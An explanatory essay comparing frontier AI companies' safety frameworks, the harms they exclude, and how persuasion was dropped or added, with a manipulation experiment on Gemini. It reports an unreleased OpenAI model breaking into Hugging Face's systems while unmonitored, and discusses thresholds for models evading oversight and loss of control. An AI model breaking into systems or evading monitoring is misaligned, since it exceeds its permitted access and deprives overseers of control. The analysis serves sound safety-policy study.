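# Harms left out of AI developers' safety frameworks, and the case for including them

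## What a safety framework does, and what it means to leave a harm out

A safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models sets out which severe dangers it tests for and what it does when a model poses one of them. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and several add loss of human control over AI systems. They generally leave out job loss, environmental harm and emotional dependence on chatbots, and very few cover discrimination. Under its framework, a company can delay or stop a model's release because of a danger the framework covers, but it has usually published no such rule for other dangers.

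METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year, and OpenAI followed in December. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, recounts that Anthropic's first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish frameworks of this sort, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

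Developers keep revising their frameworks. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but cannot promise to follow alone. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The basic structure of the frameworks has changed less than the promises in them, and it is easiest to understand by following how a framework handles one danger.

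### From threat scenario to release: biological weapons

The work starts with a threat model, which is an account of how the harm could come about. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two ways to build one. Analysts can begin with a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and ask how a model might help someone bring it about. Or they can begin with what a model can do and ask how someone might abuse it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) gives a typical threat model for biology. Many dangerous pathogens are out of reach of non-experts, who do not know how much harm the pathogens could do or how to obtain and use them. A model that filled those gaps would leave society more exposed to malicious amateurs.

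The company then has to decide how much help is too much, which it does by setting capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for biology and chemistry. A model is "High" if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI measures the help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so a model does not count as High for repeating what a search engine already offered. Anthropic has similar thresholds, called CB-1, for help with known weapons, and CB-2, for replacing the rare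 expertise needed to develop novel ones.

Testers cannot watch anyone make a weapon, so they measure stand-ins. Some tests put questions written with biologists to the model and score the answers. In others, called uplift trials, novices attempt a relevant task with the model's help, and the testers look at how far it got them. For the models in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company combined human-run trials with automated ones, including tasks in designing RNA sequences and in predicting whether altered virus shells can package genetic material. (A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. This one runs to more than 200 pages.)

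The results alone rarely settle the matter. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In June it had written that the CB-2 judgement for the previous model, Mythos 5, was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a web browser and other tools, and treated it as High in biology without definitive evidence that it deserved the label. OpenAI chose caution despite its doubt, and such caution is a large part of the benefit of including a harm in a framework.

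When a model crosses a threshold, the company must add safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the clearest public account of what this involves. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, screen what users ask and what the model produces. When a classifier detects a sensitive biology task, the request goes to a less capable model instead. But harmful and beneficial requests can look alike. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist or a poisoner could ask for help with that kind of work. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier and cut the number of diverted requests by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday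 health and educational questions. It continued to block requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design.

The last step is the release gate, a rule that a company may not deploy a model until the model meets a stated condition. OpenAI's condition is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from any model that reaches High. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The Frontier Model Forum calls the whole arrangement an "if-then" structure, because if a model has a given capability, then the company must have specified safeguards in place before going further.

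In practice, a gate usually changes the form in which a model is released and seldom keeps it off the market. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone with the biology and cybersecurity safeguards on, and gives vetted organisations access to Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. The November release, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), kept that split. Anthropic estimated that holding Fable 5 back until the classifiers were more precise would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

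The company also judges for itself whether a model has passed. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records that, in outside testing on a set of biology prompts, the model refused 66% of the high-risk ones and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models on the same test refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and released it because it judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. The two findings are compatible, since refusal is only one kind of safeguard and SecureBio ran its test before the launch. But the decision depends heavily on what the company takes "sufficiently" to mean. So even for the danger that frameworks handle most thoroughly, a release gate is a published procedure for reaching a judgement that outsiders cannot easily check.

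### Three kinds of exclusion

If a safety framework leaves out a harm, it sets no threshold for that harm and doesn't make development or deployment decisions depend on it. Frameworks can leave out a harm in more than one way, and treating these cases as the same makes the companies look either more negligent or more thorough than they are.

A harm is left out most completely when no company policy covers it. Nobody at the company then has the job of measuring it, and there is no rule for what to do if it turns out to be large. Outsiders can't easily establish that a harm has been left out this way, because a company may deal with a subject in a document that few people read, but system cards give some indication. The contents list of Anthropic's September card has headings on subjects ranging from disordered eating to model welfare, but none for energy use or effects on employment. The card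 does report how well the model performs real-world professional tasks, but it presents this as an achievement, in the chapter on capabilities.

A second possibility is that the company handles the harm under another policy, without a release gate. Both leading developers describe their approach this way. OpenAI notes that its wider "safety stack" addresses many risks below the bar it sets for the framework. Anthropic refers concerns other than catastrophic risk to its research on societal impacts and to its Usage Policy, which lists what customers may not do with its models. Both do real work on such harms. The September card, for example, reports baseline safety tests (routine tests that lie outside the safety framework) on subjects including bias, suicide and self-harm. But these tests have no published consequence. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful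 requests somewhat more often than its recent models had. It reported the result, noted that safety instructions on its own chat site helped, and released the model. That may well have been the right decision, but no threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy depended on the result, whereas a finding that the model had reached CB-2 would have called for protections over a wider range of uses.

Finally, a harm may appear only in a document that the company wrote to comply with a law. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. The new framework covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not track. Harmful manipulation means using a model to distort people's behaviour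 through influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns. OpenAI also undertakes in the new framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. But it defines graded risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and none for manipulation, which it considers better suited to monitoring after release than to testing before it. Without a tier, no test result counts as too high, so it is hard to see what would lead OpenAI to withhold a model because of manipulation risk. Anthropic similarly has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties.

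Naming a harm in a framework is not enough either. Two of the twelve companies in METR's survey list discrimination. NVIDIA includes unlawful discrimination "at-scale", and Cohere includes outputs that lead to an illegal discriminatory outcome. But METR found neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting deployment in either company's document. By METR's account, then, the two frameworks that come closest to covering an excluded harm are among those with the fewest provisions for acting on it. A harm therefore counts as tracked here only if a framework both names it and ties it to tests and required safeguards.

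### The four main excluded harms

Saying that a framework leaves out a harm requires a list of harms it could have included, preferably one that neither the companies nor their critics drew up. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications, recorded each as its source presented it, and sorted them into seven domains with 24 subdomains. The group, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did not rank the risks by importance.

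| Domain | Share of the classifications that discuss it | Main excluded harms in it | Dangers in it that frameworks commonly track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | Discrimination | |
| Privacy and security | 68% | | |
| Misinformation | 46% | | |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 71% | | Weapons, cyberattacks |
| Human-computer interaction | 49% | Emotional dependence | |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 76% | Job loss, environmental costs | |
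| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 75% | | Loss of control, automated AI research |

Discrimination means that an AI system treats people unequally, often by race or gender, or works less well for some groups than for others. The repository has separate subdomains for unequal treatment and unequal performance. Job loss belongs to a subdomain on inequality and employment, which covers both the automation of jobs and the declining quality of those that remain. Environmental harm comes from the energy that data centres use and from the materials and carbon emissions involved in making AI hardware. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional support in a way that damages a person's wellbeing, relationships or daily life. Slattery and colleagues place it under "overreliance and unsafe use", alongside more practical kinds of misplaced trust, such as depending on a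 chatbot in a medical emergency.

The tracked dangers fall in two of the seven domains, and the four excluded harms fall in three others. This split does not match how often the classifications mention each subject. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of them, against 57% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Employment appears in 41%, environmental harm in 38% and overreliance in 32%, all ahead of the subdomain on AI systems that possess dangerous capabilities, at 25%. These figures count mentions and do not measure how severe a harm is. A short list is also not necessarily a fault, since even these classifications, written by people with no product to sell, covered an average of only 8 of the 24 subdomains.

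There are two obvious explanations for this gap. Developers say that frameworks exist for dangers that ordinary risk management cannot handle. The Frontier Model Forum describes these as dangers where a model adds something that existing tools do not, and where there is a credible path to severe, large-scale harm that could happen suddenly or be irreversible. On this view, discrimination or job loss may be serious, but a release gate is the wrong tool for addressing it. The less charitable explanation is that a gate on any of the excluded harms could affect a developer's main business. Anthropic could block nearly every biology question and still have a product for most of its customers. The excluded harms are harder to separate from ordinary use, since every query uses energy, job loss may follow from the usefulness that companies pay for, and emotional dependence grows out of conversations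 that users choose to continue.

The narrow scope may be a principled focus, a convenient exclusion, or partly both. If it is principled, we would expect developers to apply their stated criteria consistently, even to harms that would be expensive to control, and to give the excluded harms serious attention under other policies. If it is a matter of convenience, we would expect them to make exceptions where applying the criteria would cost them money, and to weaken those other policies under commercial pressure.

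## What the company frameworks track and what they omit

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all give roughly the same reason for the short lists in their frameworks. They say a framework is for the worst outcomes, and other policies deal with the rest. The companies differ on how bad an outcome has to be for a framework to cover it, and only OpenAI gives a number. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026), version 2 of OpenAI's (April 2025) and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the successor to the Google DeepMind document of 2024.

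| Company | Dangers with capability thresholds | Severity bar | Stated reason for the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields | "Catastrophic", meaning the most severe potential harms; no figure | To keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most |
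| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | To give the most severe risks attention that matches their size |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and loss of control | "Severe", with a lower "significant" level for some dangers; no figure for either | To address severe risks from highly capable models, while other company practices address other risks |

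None of the three companies sets a threshold for discrimination, job loss, environmental harm or emotional dependence. Their lists of tracked risks also differ more than one would expect from their shared reasoning. Only chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research appear on all three.

### How severe a harm has to be

OpenAI sets a very high threshold for severe harm, which it defines as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, OpenAI uses a damage threshold more than a hundred times lower, counting risks of $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths, from a single incident.

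OpenAI's bar is higher, but it doesn't require the damage to come from a single incident. By the definition alone, a harm that killed thousands of people one at a time over several years would be severe. Job loss that cost hundreds of billions of dollars might also be severe, although OpenAI doesn't define economic damage and may not have had lost wages in mind. The size requirement therefore doesn't by itself explain why OpenAI leaves out cumulative harms, and any restriction on how quickly a harm arrives must come from the company's other criteria.

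Anthropic's standard is harder to apply. In a footnote, Anthropic says "catastrophic risk" covers the worst harms that advanced AI might cause, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, in separate documents. It comes closest to giving a figure in another footnote, on novel weapons, where it refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. Very rapid job loss could arguably fit the definition by destabilising global systems, but Anthropic would not have to agree, and the definition sets no threshold for job loss.

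Anthropic says catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important", but it leaves the others to separate policies. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it has to explain whether the benefits of its models to the world justify the risks. These reports cover only catastrophic risks, but the policy governing them does not limit the benefits in the same way. Anthropic could therefore count the economic value of automated office work in a model's favour without having to count the jobs lost against it. Weighing catastrophic risks against every kind of benefit would be a reasonable way to judge whether those risks are worth taking, but a poor way to judge whether a model does more good than harm overall.

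Google does not define "severe", but in April 2026 it introduced a lower level of harm, "significant but not severe", with its own capability thresholds. One of these covers help with smaller chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Another covers models that are good enough at evading basic oversight that Google cannot rule out that they will significantly undermine human control. Before releasing a model that reaches the lower level, Google still has to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it doesn't have to write a safety case, a structured argument that a severe risk is under control.

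A framework can include less severe harms, with less strict conditions for release, and still give most attention to the worst ones. This weakens the argument that a company must choose between listing a few catastrophes and listing every harm. Google has so far used its level for less severe harms only for smaller versions of dangers it already tracked, though it says it may add others.

### Where the three lists differ

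The most surprising gap is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks. Anthropic nevertheless sells Fable with cybersecurity safeguards on, so a company can evidently restrict a model because of a danger its framework sets no threshold for. This is somewhat reassuring, since companies could do the same for the other excluded harms. But Anthropic could also relax these safeguards at any time without breaching a threshold in the policy, and outsiders would have no threshold there to hold the company to.

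Only Google lists harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) added it five months after OpenAI dropped its similar category, persuasion. A model meets Google's threshold, which Google calls exploratory, if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, leading to additional harm on a severe scale. Google accepts that this kind of harm would develop more slowly than others and that society has ways of defending itself. These are familiar reasons for leaving a harm out of a framework, but Google still tracks manipulation and treats them as reasons for less expensive security around the model.

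All three companies track automated AI research by asking how much of a skilled person's work a model can take over. Google's most demanding threshold is a model that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It would also count a doubling in the pace of AI progress if automated research was plausibly a large part of the cause. OpenAI's lower threshold is a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineering assistant would have in 2024.

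Three companies have written thresholds for AI doing the work of their own research staff. They measure this because faster AI research could bring other dangers sooner, not because the researchers might lose their jobs. Still, these thresholds suggest that companies could write similar ones for AI doing other people's jobs. Job loss across a whole economy is harder to measure because it depends on how employers use a model as well as on what the model can do.

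A framework can also set a threshold for a harm that depends on how people use a model. Anthropic heads its list "Capability or usage threshold", and one of the four entries depends partly on usage. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some ability to act on their own and deceive. The same model would pose less of this risk if a company used it only to summarise documents. Emotional dependence similarly varies with how many people confide in a chatbot and for how long, so a developer could define a threshold for it partly in those terms.

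Environmental harm is the furthest from anything the companies track. Anthropic mentions energy in its thresholds, but as a field of research where very rapid progress could upset the global balance of power.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI is the only one of the three whose framework contains a general test for what belongs in it. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

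1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path by which frontier AI could lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model would produce harm above the severity bar.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with those perpetrators or at that cost, using existing tools such as those available in 2021.
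5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms immediately, or the harms are inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The last two of OpenAI's criteria are less strict than their names suggest. An old kind of harm can count as net new if AI makes it much cheaper to cause or lets new people cause it. A slow harm can meet the fifth criterion if nobody could repair it. OpenAI notes that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria.

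OpenAI keeps a second list, called Research Categories, of dangers that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. It promises to develop threat models and tests for these, and may later track them. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to this list. It explained that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting, and that there are physical obstacles such as access to fissile material. Most people consider nuclear weapons a serious concern, and safeguards against them would lose OpenAI very little business, so the move is good evidence that the company sometimes applies its criteria for the reasons it gives.

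OpenAI is more flexible about AI self-improvement. It tracks this category because a hard-to-monitor acceleration in AI abilities could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. The threshold itself doesn't specify who would be harmed or how. This concern seems sensible, but it means that OpenAI will track a danger with an indirect and uncertain route to severe harm when it considers that danger important enough.

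OpenAI gave a less complete explanation for persuasion. It wrote that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria and referred to its definition of severe harm, but it didn't identify which criterion they fail. The reason it explained most fully was that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", which may well be true but is not one of the five criteria. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, lists the other measures OpenAI would rely on, including limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning.

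OpenAI mentions two of the four excluded harms in the same discussion. It says it continues to study models' persuasive and relational abilities, including their effects on emotional wellbeing, and to work on preventing bias in its products. But it does not apply the five criteria to either subject or make either a Research Category. A reader therefore can't tell whether OpenAI assessed emotional dependence against the criteria and found that it fell short of them, or never assessed it for the framework.

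OpenAI is revising the framework, but its published plans do not suggest a wider list of harms. The revision followed two events in the summer of 2026. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also found early evidence that another model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company needs a broader approach than the existing framework, with monitoring, alignment and security at more stages of a model's training. It does not mention discrimination, employment, energy or emotional dependence.

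OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But the 2025 thresholds were still in use in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra is the first model the company has rated Critical for cyberattacks, and quotes those thresholds to support the rating. If a company is struggling to keep its rules up to date for the dangers it already tracks, it has a legitimate reason not to add more.

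The episode also gives some idea of how much disruption a company will accept to control a tracked harm. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold until late August, and introduced monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. These are substantial sacrifices, and they are evidence against the view that frameworks contain only promises that are easy to keep. But one of OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's systems, so OpenAI had urgent reasons to act even without a framework.

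### How well companies explain their choices

The most detailed comparison across the industry comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who oversees the decisions. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total score.

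The researchers scored each company on every criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A bare acknowledgement earned 10% and a partial treatment 25%. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossibly strict standard does not fully explain the low scores.

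Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four kinds of danger. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they exclude others. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for inclusion but do not show how the excluded categories fail to meet them. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's score calls for some caution.

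These findings may be only weak evidence for the charge of convenience, even though a company with good reasons for leaving out a harm would presumably give them. The researchers looked mainly for four other dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four, and it tracked none of the four excluded harms. The missing explanations that the researchers mention are for manipulation and some loss-of-control risks. A gate on loss of control would not threaten a chatbot business the way a gate on emotional dependence might. If companies explain both kinds of exclusion equally badly, poor documentation is at least as likely a cause as commercial motive.

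The smaller gaps between companies also suggest uneven documentation more than a common plan. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta highest, and xAI second, for describing how harm might come about. In one of Meta's scenarios, AI breaks into a large company's fully patched network with no human help at any stage. Microsoft scored only 7% for identifying risks, level with Cohere and Naver, but 28% for its measures to deal with them, behind only Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon's overall score of 18% matched the median.

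The study found that no company committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk not already on its list, and almost all scored zero on this measure. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three described a search for new categories. Without such a search, a harm gets into a framework only if someone at the company already thinks it belongs there.

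The Hugging Face incident shows that this judgement can be wrong. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had tracked the danger of cyberattacks for years, and companies are unlikely to be better at noticing dangers they don't routinely test for.

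Some of the scores are now out of date. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and finished before version 3.0 came out in February 2026. For Google DeepMind, they must have used the September 2025 version, which was the first to include manipulation. Anthropic's current policy requires it to state in each Risk Report how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess. Google now says it continues to look for other areas where significant or severe risks may arise. Both changes are improvements, but Anthropic's requirement covers only catastrophic risks, so the company need not explain why it leaves out discrimination, and Google gives few details of how it would recognise a new area.

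Scores for documents also have limits that no update would fix. Stelling and colleagues measured whether a company had written down a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although it had promised to publish such results. Conversely, a company with careful staff and a short framework could do better in practice than its score implies. The study is therefore strong evidence that companies explain their scope badly in public, but much weaker evidence about how they decide on it in private.

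### NVIDIA and Cohere

The two companies that name discrimination in their frameworks show what including an otherwise excluded harm looks like at present. One of them is NVIDIA. According to METR, its framework has no thresholds or halting conditions, so a finding that a model discriminates on a large scale would not oblige the company to take any particular action. In the SaferAI study, NVIDIA scored 14% for its measures to deal with risk, against a median of 21%.

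Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models mainly to businesses, names discrimination in its framework but explicitly leaves out nuclear and radiological risks and AI systems that act or copy themselves without human control. It argues that studies of how likely these dangers are to cause real harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency", as Stelling and colleagues quote it, and often lack clear threat models.

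Cohere's approach is almost the reverse of OpenAI's. OpenAI writes that significant safeguards may be needed against harms that have never occurred, and it requires a risk to be net new, which favours dangers with little precedent. Cohere asks for established evidence first, which favours harms that people have already suffered. Both positions are defensible, since an unprecedented disaster leaves no earlier cases to learn from, while a framework built on speculation can direct effort away from people whom AI is harming now. The choice between them largely determines whether a framework covers discrimination or loss of control.

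Cohere's framework is a poor test of whether its approach would work because, like NVIDIA's, it lacks thresholds and halting conditions. It scored 12% for its measures to deal with risk and had the lowest overall score of the twelve.

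## How persuasion was dropped by one company and added by another

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, and five months later Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Both companies said they were focusing on severe harm, and both could draw on much the same research. Their decisions therefore indicate how much freedom a company has in choosing what its framework covers.

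### OpenAI's persuasion category

Persuasion was one of four dangers that OpenAI (2023) tracked in the first version of its framework, along with cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The category covered the use of a model to change what people believe or to get them to act, whether through a fixed text or in conversation. OpenAI was mainly concerned about cost. Highly persuasive material usually takes people a lot of work, but a model could produce any amount of content, up to its own level of skill, for almost nothing. OpenAI rated models on four levels:

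| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI expected to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Match typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Significant help for biased journalism, election campaigns and scams |
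| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI planned to test each model with and without its safeguards. For the tests without safeguards, it would also train versions of the model for the misuse in question, to get closer to the worst case. Tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) counted towards the persuasion rating. OpenAI could release only models rated Medium or lower with safeguards on.

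OpenAI described its levels as speculative, and it is unclear how a tester would recognise a country-wide change agent. The lower levels were more practical to test, because researchers can run experiments comparing a model's writing with ordinary human writing. OpenAI's recent models had already reached Medium by April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. Any higher rating would have triggered the release gate.

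### Why OpenAI dropped it

OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit its five criteria and planned to deal with it in other ways. Its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI also has limits on political campaigning and investigates misuse such as influence operations. It supported state legislation in Florida and California on recording where AI-generated content comes from. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would therefore stop assessing models for persuasion risk before releasing them.

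There is a reasonable case for the change. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework is meant to focus on catastrophic risks and is "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". A safety researcher from outside the company told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with weapons or cyberattacks. Persuasion can also do good, as when researchers at Cornell and MIT found that chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories. An influence operation needs accounts and an audience, and a company can only look for those once people are using the model. The legislation on content origins is less relevant, because it may help people spot a forged video but does little about persuasion by a chatbot that people already know is AI.

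Several of the experts Goldman and Kahn quoted were unconvinced. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other research centres, said that OpenAI had ignored context and that persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be a troubling trend if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to posing it.

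The timing is weak evidence of a commercial motive, though it does look bad. The step from Medium to High was large, from the persuasiveness of an average opinion piece to that of someone who can sway a country. In the same update, OpenAI removed the Medium limit for every category, so keeping persuasion in the framework would not have blocked a High model outright. It would still have required OpenAI to design safeguards against persuasion, which might have been difficult without making the chatbot worse at explaining and arguing.

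The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made the most detailed objection, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He could find only one criterion that might rule persuasion out, the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He agreed that it makes sense to leave out harms that people can fix after they begin, but argued that a very persuasive model could persuade people not to try to reverse its effects. He also doubted that society could cope with a model at the old Critical level, even with advance warning. He thought OpenAI was concerned about "mundane and reversible" problems from persuasion, and that the threat might not stay that way.

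This argument is strong for the Critical level and much weaker for the Medium-level models OpenAI had. But a company writes a framework partly to prepare for models it does not have yet. Mowshowitz also noted that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a Research Category, the status it gave nuclear weapons.

### Google's threshold

Google, by contrast, added a threshold for manipulation to its framework on 22 September 2025. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained that the threshold applied the company's earlier research on manipulation. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had already assessed persuasion and manipulation as one of seven risk areas that July, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

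A model reaches Google's threshold if, by interacting with people, it can systematically and substantially change what they believe and do in particular high-stakes situations, and if one could reasonably expect extra harm on a severe scale to follow. Google warned that this exploratory threshold might change substantially, but it still requires an internal body to approve a safety case before it offers such a model to the public.

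The gate leaves much to Google's judgement. The framework doesn't list the high-stakes contexts. Google may also consider whether other companies' models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case its own release adds little risk. This allowance could matter a great deal because persuasive chatbots are already widely available.

In April 2026 Google kept the wording but raised the recommended security for such a model to the level it recommends for its weapons and cyberattack thresholds. It did not give manipulation one of its new thresholds for significant but less severe harm, so a model that manipulated many people in modest ways would not reach any threshold.

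### Testing manipulation on people

Google included manipulation in its testing of Gemini 3 Pro, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The researchers behind those tests described their methods in full in March 2026, in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They ran nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

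Participants first rated their view on a question, such as whether police should use live facial recognition, from 0 to 100. A third of them read cards that favoured one side. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other half, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained this at the end.

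The table gives the percentage of people who changed sides, among those who first opposed the position that the cards or the model favoured. The percentages come from the researchers' participant counts.

| Subject | Read cards | Talked with the model, no instruction to manipulate | Talked with the model, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
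| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model was clearly more persuasive than the cards on investments and policy. On health it did better only when the researchers told it to manipulate, and the 41% is not reliably different from the 46%. Effects on behaviour were smaller. The model made people more likely to sign a petition or invest their bonus, but it had no clear effect on donations or on whether they paid for a supplement. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on almost every measure, so a company can't safely assume that results from one country hold elsewhere.

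Akbulut and colleagues also used another AI model to count manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. Gemini used these tactics in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. But it usually changed about as many minds with the instructions as without them, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. A company that counted only manipulative tactics could therefore misjudge how much influence a model has.

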